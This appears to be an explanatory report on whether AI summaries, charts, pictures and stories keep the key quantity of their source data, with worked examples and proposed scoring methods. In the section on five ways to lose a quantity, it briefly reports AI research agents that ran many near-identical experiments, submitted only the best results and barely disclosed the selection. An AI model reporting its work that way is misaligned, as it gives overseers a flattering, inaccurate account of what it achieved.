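# How faithfully AI turns data into summaries, charts, pictures and stories, and how to test it

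## What it means for a rendering to keep or lose the key quantity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now turn a great deal of data into forms that people will read or look at. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, can condense a clinical trial into three sentences or write the code for a chart. An image generator can draw an infographic from a written request. Each product is a rendering, which puts data or a document into a new form such as a summary, chart, picture or story. The original is the source record, which may be a table of trial results, a company's accounts, a government report or a log of accidents.

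A rendering has to leave out most of its record, but it can mislead readers if it changes or drops the key quantity, the number their conclusion depends on. The key quantity includes the number's unit, denominator (out of how many), population, period and margin of uncertainty. If any of these is missing, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion even when the digits are right.

### One trial, rendered four ways

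Take an invented trial. Researchers give a drug to 10,000 adults aged 60 to 75 and a placebo to 10,000 others of the same ages, and follow everyone for five years. Twenty people on the placebo have a stroke, against ten on the drug. The rest is arithmetic:

- The risk of a stroke is 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2% on the placebo and 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% on the drug.
- The absolute difference is 0.1 percentage points, or one stroke fewer per 1,000 people.
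- The relative reduction is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50%.
- The number needed to treat, meaning how many people must take the drug for five years to prevent one stroke, is 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000.

With so few strokes, chance could account for much of the gap. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

0.001 ± 1.96 × √(0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 10,000 + 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.001 ± 0.00107,

which runs from about −0.01 to 0.21 percentage points. The trial is compatible with a drug that prevents two strokes per thousand people and also, just about, with a drug that does nothing.

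A 65-year-old who wonders whether to take the drug needs the absolute difference, with the ages, the five years and the interval attached. Four renderings could each carry the words "based on the trial" and leave that reader with a wrong idea of the benefit:

- A summary: "The drug halves the risk of stroke." Nothing tells the reader that the risk was one in 500 to begin with.
- A chart with bars at 0.2% and 0.1%, on an axis that starts at 0.08%. One bar stands six times as tall as the other, where the data call for twice.
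- A picture of two rows of ten people, with two shaded in the first row and one in the second. Both risks come out a hundred times too high.
- A story about a woman of 66 who turns the drug down and has a stroke. Twenty people in the placebo group had that experience and 9,980 did not.

### Faithful to the record, or true of the world

A rendering is faithful if it agrees with its source record, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. Suppose a clerk had typed 200 strokes into the trial record instead of 20. A summary that reports 200 would be faithful but false. A writer who remembers the original paper might put 20 instead, which would make the summary true but unfaithful to the record.

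A language model may "correct" a record that conflicts with its knowledge of the world. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They took facts of local Czech and Slovak interest, replaced names, places and dates with false ones of the same type, and asked nine models to write the results as sentences. One model, Llama 4 Scout, gave the historical year of the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, when the altered data said 2013, even though its instructions were to preserve every value exactly. Overall, though, the models rendered false data almost as faithfully as true data, with scores differing by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model did the scoring, and a gap that small is hard to separate from the scorer's own bias.

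Anyone who checks a rendering has to decide whether to test its faithfulness or its accuracy. Testing faithfulness only requires comparing the rendering with the record. Because a perfect copy of an inaccurate record is also inaccurate, testing accuracy requires comparing the rendering with the world.

Research on automatic summarization divides unfaithfulness further, following *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The paper separated "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add material that nobody could infer from it. Annotators read five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by models and one by the article's journalist. Between 17% and 20% of the models' summaries misrepresented something, and between 63% and 72% added something. Those rates come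 from the small models of 2020 and are out of date. The result for the journalists has lasted better, and 73% of their summaries also added material. Their additions were presumably true, since they knew the story, whereas over 90% of the models' additions were wrong. Adding to a source is unfaithful in the strict sense, but whether it does harm depends on what the writer adds.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of summary sentence that the source document alone does not support. A sentence is contradicting if the source implies that it is false. It is fabricated if the source implies neither the sentence nor its opposite, and adding outside knowledge still does not imply the sentence. It is "out-dependent" if the source alone does not imply it but the source and outside knowledge together do. For the invented trial, "the drug cut strokes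 by 70%" contradicts the record, "patients tolerated the drug well" is a fabrication, and "a stroke can cause lasting disability" depends on outside knowledge. In 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, about 9% on average were out-dependent. GPT-5, then a leading model, hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences.

The older terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", have changed meaning. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the newer benchmark HalluLens uses "intrinsic" for anything the supplied material does not support and "extrinsic" for anything the model's training data do not support. An invented side effect in a trial summary would be extrinsic in the 2020 sense but intrinsic in the new one, so "contradiction" and "addition" are safer words.

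Renderings most often fail by leaving out the key quantity, even when the data support every statement in them. "Half as many people had a stroke on the drug" neither contradicts the trial record nor adds to it, so the record fully supports it by the definitions of Ding and colleagues. But the reader still can't tell whether the benefit is worth a daily pill, because the sentence leaves out how common strokes were.

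### Five ways to lose a quantity

The most obvious way for a rendering to lose the key quantity is to change its value. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a real example in which a report cited the correct British government page for a competition inquiry into Amazon but stated that the inquiry closed in February 2024. The timetable on that page gives 3 November.

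A rendering can also keep the value but drop the denominator or the uncertainty. "50% lower" fits both a fall from 2% to 1%, where 100 people must take a drug to spare one of them, and the invented trial, where 1,000 must take it. Such wording is well known to affect judgment in medicine. Clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, although both descriptions can refer to the same drug.

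Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how well ordinary readers can judge a risk when a story leaves out the underlying numbers. Working with the BBC, they used two versions of a live news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some visitors read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, others that it lowered it from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. In the first group, 189 people then guessed the underlying risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close, but 97% of the individuals were wrong, and the median error on the higher risk was 11 percentage points. Readers of the second version only had to remember the numbers, and their median error was zero. They found the story just as interesting. The respondents had chosen to take part and were older and better educated than the public, so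 the typical reader may do worse. The researchers also doubt that the median guesses would be as accurate for a rarer risk.

The British drug industry's code of practice, quoted in *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, forbids mentioning relative risk without absolute risk. Scientific papers have been less strict. An older review described in the same article found absolute measures in 5% of 359 trial reports from 1989 to 1998. The person making a rendering therefore sometimes has to recover the denominator from the raw counts, because the record's own summary omits it.

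A third kind of loss occurs when a rendering widens the scope of a finding. For example, "adults aged 60 to 75" becomes "people", five years becomes a lifetime, or a result in mice becomes a result in patients. Language models and human writers both tend to do this.

A drawing can distort the data even when every label is right, as in the chart with the cut axis. The usual measure of this distortion is the lie factor, the size of an effect as drawn divided by its size in the data.

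The last failure is unrepresentative selection, where each item is real but the choice of items misleads. The woman of 66 is one example. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes another from a study of AI research agents, which run experiments and write them up. The agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all.

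### What a citation or a matching number proves

It is quick and worthwhile to check whether a rendering cites its source and whether its numbers appear there, but each check misses most of the losses above.

A cited page may not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write research reports with links, then fetched the linked pages. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A language model calibrated against human reviewers made these judgments and counted doubtful cases as failures. Some of the claims it marked as unsupported may therefore be true, but a reader could not confirm them by following the link.

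Finding a number in the source record does little to establish that it was reported correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from papers by AI agents back to the agents' own files, by hand, and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for computing overhead, but the matching 1.57 in the log was a time in seconds on an unrelated line. Another reported the baseline's score as the new method's. A program that checked only whether the value appeared anywhere accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

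Those files held thousands of values, which makes accidental matches easy. A small table offers fewer, but they can still happen. The invented trial has only two risks, yet "0.2% of people on the drug had a stroke" would pass because 0.2% appears in the other row. Checking for a matching number therefore catches some changed values, but it misses cases where the right number appears with the wrong ages, above a bar of the wrong height, or beside the example of one unusual patient.

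Checkers miss omitted denominators for a simpler reason, which is that there is no text to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, assembled 80 pairs of summaries in which one summary left out a particular fact from the source and the other included it. In 20 pairs, that fact was a quantity. Exact matching scored 0.512 at telling which summary had the omission, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a language model that judges AI-written clinical notes in actual use. They state that information missing from the note is not an error and that the judge must not flag it. A checker following those instructions would pass "half as many strokes" with the denominator missing.

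### How often people did this

People exaggerated research findings before AI did. The best-known measurement of this is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). The study collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from correlational data, and conclusions about humans from studies of animals, cells or simulations. It rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

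The researchers always used the paper as the baseline, and they stated that the paper itself might be exaggerated. In the terms used above, they measured faithfulness but not accuracy.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the exercise with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The last two columns below give the share of news stories that exaggerated, first when the press release did and then when it did not.

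| Kind of exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News, 2011 | News, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

Each rate has its own denominator because not every release could contain all three kinds. A study of mice, for instance, isn't counted among correlational claims about people. In 2011 the denominators were 213, 182 and 105 releases, respectively.

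The later sample supports the second and third rows well but not the first, because the link between release and news disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to less disease and a press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, the coding counts the warning as exaggerated advice. The fall in the third row may have a cause outside science writing, since many of the universities had by then promised to be open about their animal research.

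Both studies are observational, so they cannot prove that the press release caused the news story's exaggeration. The press officer and the reporter might each have overstated the paper independently, if its findings were easy to overstate. Sumner and colleagues think the exaggeration more likely came through the releases, because other research also suggests that they are the main source of science news.

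People overstate findings in roughly a fifth to a half of press releases, depending on the kind of claim, which gives a baseline for judging AI. This range covers the scope and strength of claims, not how often the numbers themselves were kept. For denominators, Farmer and colleagues cite an older finding that only 55% of medical journals' press releases comparing two groups gave the base rates.

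Exaggerated press releases did not get significantly more news coverage in either British sample, although Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

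## How to write down the key quantity and score a rendering against it

Evaluators have to write down the key quantity before they look at a rendering. Someone who reads a fluent summary first and then decides what it should have contained will easily excuse what it left out. Writing the quantity down takes four steps.

### Filling in the form

The key quantity depends on the reader as well as the data, so the first step is to choose the conclusion that the reader should be able to draw. For the 65-year-old considering the stroke drug, that conclusion might be that five years of treatment would prevent a stroke in about one person in 1,000, and possibly in nobody. A health ministry with a million eligible citizens would want a different conclusion from the same trial, that the drug might prevent about 1,000 strokes in five years.

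The second step is to record the quantity field by field. The third is to set a tolerance for each field, meaning the largest departure from the record that still counts as keeping it. The fourth is to decide which fields a rendering may omit. For the 65-year-old, the finished form could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What passes | May a rendering omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 (10 strokes against 20) | 0.1 after rounding; counts exact | No |
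| Unit | Percentage points | "1 in 1,000" passes, "0.1%" fails | No |
| Denominator | 10,000 people in each group | Any equivalent, such as "per 1,000" | No |
| Population | Adults aged 60 to 75 | "Older people" fails | No |
| Period | Five years | Exact | No |
| Comparison | Drug against placebo, fewer strokes on the drug | Direction exact | No |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.21 points | A plain warning that chance could explain the gap | The figures, but not the warning |
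| Source location | Stroke counts by group in the results table | Leads to those counts | Yes |

"0.1%" fails because a reader could take it for a relative fall, from 0.2% to 0.1998%. Whoever fills in the form can set stricter rules, such as requiring the interval in figures, but must set them before seeing any output. Otherwise they may be tempted to loosen a rule to pass an attractive chart. The form includes the source location mainly so that a second person can check the form against the record, since a mistake in the form would make every faithful rendering fail.

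### How much error to allow

Most automatic tests of numbers use the relative error:

relative error = |rendered value − recorded value| ÷ |recorded value|

Tests where a model answers questions about charts usually accept a number within 5% of the correct value. The rule goes back at least to *PlotQA* (2019), which treated exact agreement as too strict for decimal answers. *ChartQA* (2022) kept it to allow for small inaccuracies when software extracts the data from an image. *ChartAgent* (2025) names ten benchmarks and models that follow the rule, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still uses it. *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited charts that AI research systems had produced. It allowed a 10% difference but also required each value to match its source in measure, unit, entity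 and period.

The 5% rule allows for error in reading a chart. But anyone who makes a chart from a table has the exact numbers, so a label that is 4% off is wrong. *EvoChart* (2024) sensibly allows no error for values printed on the chart and 5% for values that a reader has to estimate. A person scoring renderings can likewise require printed numbers to be exact after rounding and allow a few percent for measuring the height of a bar.

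A percentage limit also works badly for some kinds of number. *EvoChart* points out that 1995 and 2008 count as the same answer under the 5% rule. The rule would accept any year from 1896 to 2094 in place of 1995, which is why *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires years to match exactly. The rule can also miss large errors when percentages are close to 100. If a record gives a survival rate of 98% and a rendering gives 94%, the relative error is 4% and the rendering passes. But the implied death rate rises from 2% to 6%, an error of 200%.

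The worst case is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose unemployment is 4.1% in the north and 4.0% in the south, but a chart shows 4.0% in the north and 4.1% in the south. Each value is off by only about 2.5%, so the chart would pass at a 5% or 10% tolerance even though it shows the wrong region as worse off. A rendering can reverse the order of two values without either failing whenever the larger is less than (1 + t) ÷ (1 − t) times the smaller, where t is the tolerance. This can happen when the larger value exceeds the smaller by up to about 10.5% at a 5% tolerance, or about 22% at a 10% tolerance.

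Even when a rendering keeps the two values in the right order, acceptable errors in each can add up to a large error in the difference. With a 10% tolerance on each risk in the stroke trial, a rendering could report 0.22% against 0.09%, or 0.18% against 0.11%, and still pass. The absolute benefit could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points, and the number needed to treat from about 770 to 1,430. This is why the form has the difference as its value and a separate field for the direction of the comparison.

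Accountants have dealt with the same problem. Some companies and auditors treated misstatements under 5% as too small to matter. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accepts that threshold only as a first step, because a smaller error can still matter if, for example, it masks a change in a trend or turns a loss into income. The bulletin quotes an accounting standard whose test also suits renderings: an error matters if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced a reasonable reader's judgment.

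Demanding exact agreement everywhere also makes it harder to tell small errors from serious ones. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on wireless-network problems, compared its tolerant scoring with a version that allowed only 0.1% error. The score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 68% to 52% because many of its answers were close but not exact. The strict version marked these harmless answers wrong, along with errors of unit or magnitude that would be dangerous in a working network.

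The solution is to set a tolerance that suits each number. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026) converts units, then allows an error of up to 5% on some numerical questions and 0.1% on others. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models recall facts, gives each numerical answer its own acceptable range. It requires exact answers for counts up to 50, and generally allows an error of about 1% for quantities up to 10,000 and about 5% above that. Under this rule, the 10 and 20 strokes in the trial have to be exact.

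Their grading instructions also cover vague answers. If the right number is 120,000, "more than 50k" counts as no answer because it neither confirms nor contradicts that number. Similarly, a rendering that says "fewer than 1% of people had a stroke" is true but omits the key quantity, so the scorer should mark that quantity as lost.

### Naming the error

A tolerance determines whether a number passes, but the makers of a faulty system also need to know what kind of error it makes so they can fix it. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three people mark up 21 basketball reports that programs had written from game statistics. The annotators sorted errors into wrong numbers, wrong names, other wrong words, context errors, statements they could not check, and anything else. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report,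 including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. Today's models are far better than those programs, but the categories are still useful.

The context error is the least obvious of them. In one example, a report describes the Memphis Grizzlies' scoring and then says "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas played for the other team, so the wording misleads readers even if he did score 15. Only 19 of the 418 errors were of this kind. In *Generation Challenges* (2021), a competition to find errors in such reports, the best automatic entry found about half of the wrong words but none of the context errors.

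Finance needs finer distinctions among numbers. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, separate numerical errors from errors of time, entity and relation, such as "decreased" for "increased". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, a test on US company filings, add categories for units and scales, for faulty calculation and for unsupported comparisons. Applied to the stroke trial, a combined list looks like this:

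| Error | Faulty rendering | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Twelve people on the drug had a stroke" | The count is 10 |
| Unit or scale | "Risk on the placebo was 0.2 in 100,000" | The risk is 0.2 in 100 |
| Period | "A risk of 0.2% a year" | The 0.2% covers five years |
| Entity | "Twenty people on the drug had a stroke" | Those 20 took the placebo |
| Calculation | "The drug cut the risk by 100%" | The writer divided the difference by the drug group's risk instead of the placebo group's |
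| Comparison | "Strokes were more common on the drug" | The direction is reversed |
| Context | "In a trial of 20,000 people, only ten who took the drug had a stroke" | Readers will infer ten in 20,000 |

Several of these errors can occur even when every digit is correct. In one case from Jiang and colleagues, a model found the right percentages in a company's filings, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, turning a fall into a rise.

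Annotators also need a rule for sentences that they could correct in more than one way, because otherwise two careful people can give the same text different scores. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, when those were Solomon Hill's figures and Williams had 14 and 1. An annotator could count two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors.

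One annotator per text is too few. Thomson and Reiter used three and took the majority view. All three agreed on 124 of the 184 wrong numbers, and in 42 cases one of them marked no error, usually because they had missed it. Using five annotators was found to make little difference. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators to mark whatever was untrue of the actual game, which tests factual accuracy. To test faithfulness, annotators need to mark whatever departs from the source record.

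### From single checks to a distortion rate

Once each field has passed or failed, there are several ways to add up the results. *IGenBench* (2026), a test of infographics by image generators, reports two of them:

- Item accuracy is the number of checks passed, divided by all checks.
- Whole-rendering accuracy is the number of renderings that pass every check, divided by all renderings.

Unlike either of these, the distortion rate is specific to the key quantity. It is the share of renderings that lose that quantity, or that alter it or make it look different by more than the tolerance set in advance.

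Three hypothetical systems each produce 100 renderings, and each rendering gets ten checks. Some checks cover the key quantity, and the rest cover lesser details, such as the year of the trial. Each system fails 100 of its 1,000 checks.

| System | Where the failures fall | Item accuracy | Whole-rendering accuracy | Distortion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five in each of 20 renderings, always including the key quantity | 90% | 80% | 20% |
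| B | One in each rendering, on the key quantity in 70 of them | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| C | One in each rendering, never on the key quantity | 90% | 0% | 0% |

A, B and C have the same item accuracy. A has the highest whole-rendering accuracy, and B and C tie, although B misleads most of its readers about the main point and C misleads none. If errors were independent, about 35% of renderings (0.9¹⁰) would be free of them. Real errors often cluster, so one score can't be calculated from another, and a report on a system should give all three scores.

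The choice of denominator matters just as much with real data. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 clinical notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 contained something that the transcript did not support, a rate of 1.47%. But if each of those 191 sentences was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained an unsupported claim. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Such rates are hard to compare unless each is reported with the unit counted, such as sentences or notes.

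### Direction and severity

A distortion rate of 70% would be worrying in any system, but it leaves open whether the renderings exaggerate or understate. The signed error answers that:

signed error = (rendered effect − recorded effect) ÷ recorded effect

A rendering that gives the drug's benefit as 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.1 has a signed error of +50%, and one that gives it as 0.05 has an error of −50%. For a drawing, the signed error is the lie factor minus 1. The average signed error can't replace the distortion rate, because a system that was always wrong by 50%, half the time in each direction, would average zero. A positive error can also make a product look worse, as when a rendering exaggerates a drug's side effect.

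A missing quantity has no signed error, so omissions have to be counted separately. Suppose that 40 of system B's 70 distortions leave out the denominator, 24 exaggerate the benefit and 6 understate it. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about once in 700 tests. That would be good evidence that B tends to exaggerate, provided the 30 errors were independent.

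An error's size doesn't determine its severity. The swapped unemployment figures were each off by only 2.5%, but the chart still gave the wrong answer. Asgari and colleagues graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that standard, 84 of the 191 unsupported sentences (44%) were major, as were 286 of the 1,712 omissions the doctors found (17%). Unsupported sentences were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions.

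The same rule applies to the stroke trial, except that the decision is the reader's rather than the doctor's. Dropping the denominator is a major error because it could change that decision, while getting the year of the trial wrong is minor. The acceptable number of errors also depends on the use. Thomson and Reiter suggested fewer than one error per published sports story, and preferably 0.1, but fewer than 0.001 per report when doctors rely on the text for decisions.

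### Listing omissions and repeating the request

Many checkers split the rendering into statements and look up each one in the source record. "Researchers tested a drug against stroke in adults aged 60 to 75" gets a perfect score this way, and a system can raise its score by including less. Scoring the same sentence against the form shows that it keeps the population but leaves out everything else the reader needs.

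The list of things to look for therefore has to come from the source. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors compared each sentence of the note with the transcript to find unsupported material, then went through the transcript to find relevant sentences that the note had missed. The omission rate of 3.45% is thus a share of the 49,590 transcript sentences. Checking a single key quantity takes much less work, because the form already lists what to look for.

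One output per record is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. It could summarize the trial faithfully once and distort it the next time. Asgari and colleagues tested each version of their instructions on 25 transcripts, with one note per transcript. Between two versions, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, which they describe as a 75% reduction. With only five errors in all, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Another version raised the count from 4 to 25, a change far too large to attribute to chance.

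Repeated outputs from one record do not replace more records, however, because a model may get a confusing table wrong every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of outputs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per record and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same record. For 20 records with five outputs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 outputs carry about as much information as 100 ÷ 3, or 33, independent ones. The scorer should count every output, not just the best of the five, unless the system's users would also get to choose among five.

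Two systems being compared should also work from the same records. In Thomson and Reiter's study, three programs averaged between 15.0 and 20.9 errors per story, but each described different games, and the researchers warned against using the figures to rank the programs.

It takes many renderings to show that a distortion rate is very low. If n independent renderings contain no distortion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 100 renderings without distortion, the rate could still be about 3%. To support a claim that fewer than one medical report in 1,000 is distorted, a test would need about 3,000 reports without distortion.

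## Summaries that get the numbers wrong

To summarize a table, a language model has to find the right cell, keep its sign and unit, and often work out a change or a ratio that the table doesn't contain. Each step can go wrong in a sentence that still reads well. Suppose an invented company publishes these results:

| $ thousand | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |
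| Gross profit | 20,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Net profit | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 |

A faithful summary of the latest quarter would be: "Revenue was $45 million, 10% lower than a year earlier. Net profit was $3.6 million, or 8% of revenue."

The simplest errors are copying errors. A model that reads the wrong row may write "net profit was $18 million" when that figure is the gross profit. One that reads the wrong column may write "revenue was 12.5% higher than a year earlier" when revenue rose 12.5% from the previous quarter and fell over the year. The word "thousand" appears only in the table's heading, so a model that misses it may give revenue as $45,000 instead of $45 million. If the model drops the minus sign from −10%, it reports a decline as growth.

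Other errors come from arithmetic. Dividing the 5,000 fall in revenue by the new revenue instead of the old gives 11.1% instead of 10%. Summaries can also confuse percentages with percentage points. The net margin fell from 10% of revenue to 8%, which is a drop of two percentage points, or 20%, so "the margin fell by 2%" is wrong.

Finally, a model can invent a figure. The table has no cash flow figure, but a model may write "operating cash flow was $4.2 million" because summaries of company results usually include one.

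### Error rates before 2025

Researchers were already counting these errors before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in programs built for data-to-text generation. The basketball reports that Thomson and Reiter annotated had about nine wrong numbers each. For *Generation Challenges*, the same two researchers prepared a larger set of 60 reports by three programs and found 474 wrong numbers. The worst program averaged 10.4 per report and the best 5.5. Copying errors, such as giving a player 20 points when the table shows 10, were common, and so were calculation errors, such as getting the half-time score wrong when working it out from the first two quarters.

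Some of the word errors were also number errors. In basketball, a "double-double" means ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, so a program has to count to use the term correctly. The programs misused it 23 times.

The reports also show that systems invent details when they lack data. Errors in names rose sharply in the last sentence, which usually described the team's next game. The systems had no data about that game, so they guessed the opponent and the day, usually wrongly.

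Those programs wrote only about basketball. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) tested general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models wrote weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health statistics and short descriptions of people and places. The researchers downloaded fresh data for the test so that the models could not have seen it in training.

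People who compared the texts with the data found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the open models' outputs and in 61% of GPT-3.5's. Errors included irrelevant or uncheckable statements as well as false ones. Statements that contradicted the data appeared in 47% to 54% of the open models' outputs and 38% of GPT-3.5's. Weather forecasts, the longest texts, averaged more than eight errors each.

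Missing units were a source of error that was easy to remove. When the data gave no unit, the models guessed one. They usually guessed right for temperatures, but wind speeds were harder because they could plausibly be in kilometers per hour or meters per second. Kasner and Dušek therefore added units to the data before asking the models to write. They also deleted irrelevant fields, because the models tended to mention whatever they were given, including identifiers and timestamps.

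These rates are now out of date. ÚFAL's *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of slides from Dušek's institute in Prague, restates the 2024 result and adds that newer models do better. Kochelka and colleagues, a group that also includes Dušek, show that error rates depend heavily on a model's size. In their test with true and false facts, each model restated one to nine facts at a time, in four languages. For the two largest models, each with more than 100 billion parameters, no category of error appeared in more than 1.3% of outputs. The three smallest models invented facts in 4% to 13% of outputs, depending on whether they treated the input as fact or fiction.

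The large models' low error rates aren't directly comparable with the 2024 rates. Restating a few facts involves no arithmetic and is much easier than condensing several days of weather data. Also, a language model did the scoring. Still, large models now make few errors when copying short facts.

### Arithmetic and invention in financial text

Small and large models still differ in how well they calculate. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on eight types of financial calculation, such as growth rates, margins and earnings per share, and accepted answers within 0.1 or 1% of the exact value.

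| System | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023 | 100 | 29% |
| Ministral 3 8B, a newer model of similar size | 100 | 72% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 50 | 98% |
| Ordinary Python code | 100 | 100% |

Mistral-7B got every quarterly change, yearly change and gross margin wrong. Its answers looked plausible, which makes them dangerous in a summary. It reported a 9.44% fall as a 6.83% rise, and earnings of $3.13 a share as $0.32. Ministral 3 8B got the margins right, but it dropped the minus sign from every change it got wrong. GPT-5 made one mistake, giving an average over three quarters as 24.71 instead of 24.05.

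One error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 is reliable enough for published accounts. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model, and it had little time to reason. On the other hand, the questions asked only for a number, while someone summarizing a report also has to decide which numbers to combine.

The same researchers asked Mistral-7B for the current share prices of ten large companies. Without any data, its answers were off by 210% on average, and none came within 5%. It put Amazon at $3,400 when the price was $254. That answer matches Amazon's price before the company split its shares, so the model probably reproduced an old figure. When the researchers supplied the live prices, it copied all ten exactly, so its errors came more from missing data than from poor arithmetic.

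Training a model on financial writing can make it invent sums of money much more often. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared three versions of Mistral-7B on 240 texts, 80 of them excerpts from real company filings, and counted the outputs that contained an invented sum. The original model's rate was 5.4%. After further training on about 1,000 examples of financial prose, the rate was 82.5%. Adding financial questions and arithmetic exercises to the training raised it to 90.8% (the abstract gives 98%).

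To test whether the effect came from the arithmetic exercises or just from more training, Li and Liu trained a fourth version on the same number of examples, all of them prose. It invented sums in 64.6% of outputs. That figure is probably too low, because the model sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, but it still suggests that the kind of example mattered more than how many there were.

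Many of the invented sums were the same for different companies. Phrases such as "operating cash flow of USD 1011 million" appeared in as many as 37% to 50% of a trained model's outputs. Like the basketball programs that made up a team's next game, the models had learned which sentences such a report contains and filled in the ones for which they had no data. When a text contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented one in less than 1% of cases, and the trained versions did so in at least 90%.

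This was one small, old model, so the rates can't be applied to current commercial systems. But anyone who trains a model on an organization's past reports can easily repeat the test by giving it a few texts with no figures and checking whether figures appear in the output.

### Tests that supply the document

Larger models are harder to judge, because the best-known tests of their summaries count every unsupported statement and don't report wrong numbers separately. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs one such test as a public leaderboard. It relaunched the test in late 2025 with more than 7,700 texts, from news stories to technical manuals. Each model must summarize each text in at most a fifth of its length, using only what the text contains. Vectara's own detector then scores the summaries, and the hallucination rate is the share it flags.

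Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several much stronger models did worse, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10% and Gemini 3 Pro, then brand new, at 13.6%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex texts.

A flagged summary might contain a wrong revenue figure or only a harmless remark that the text doesn't support. A summary that drops the denominator would normally pass. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that detectors of this kind perform poorly on a difficult set of human-checked summaries. A model's rank may therefore partly depend on how often the detector misjudges its wording.

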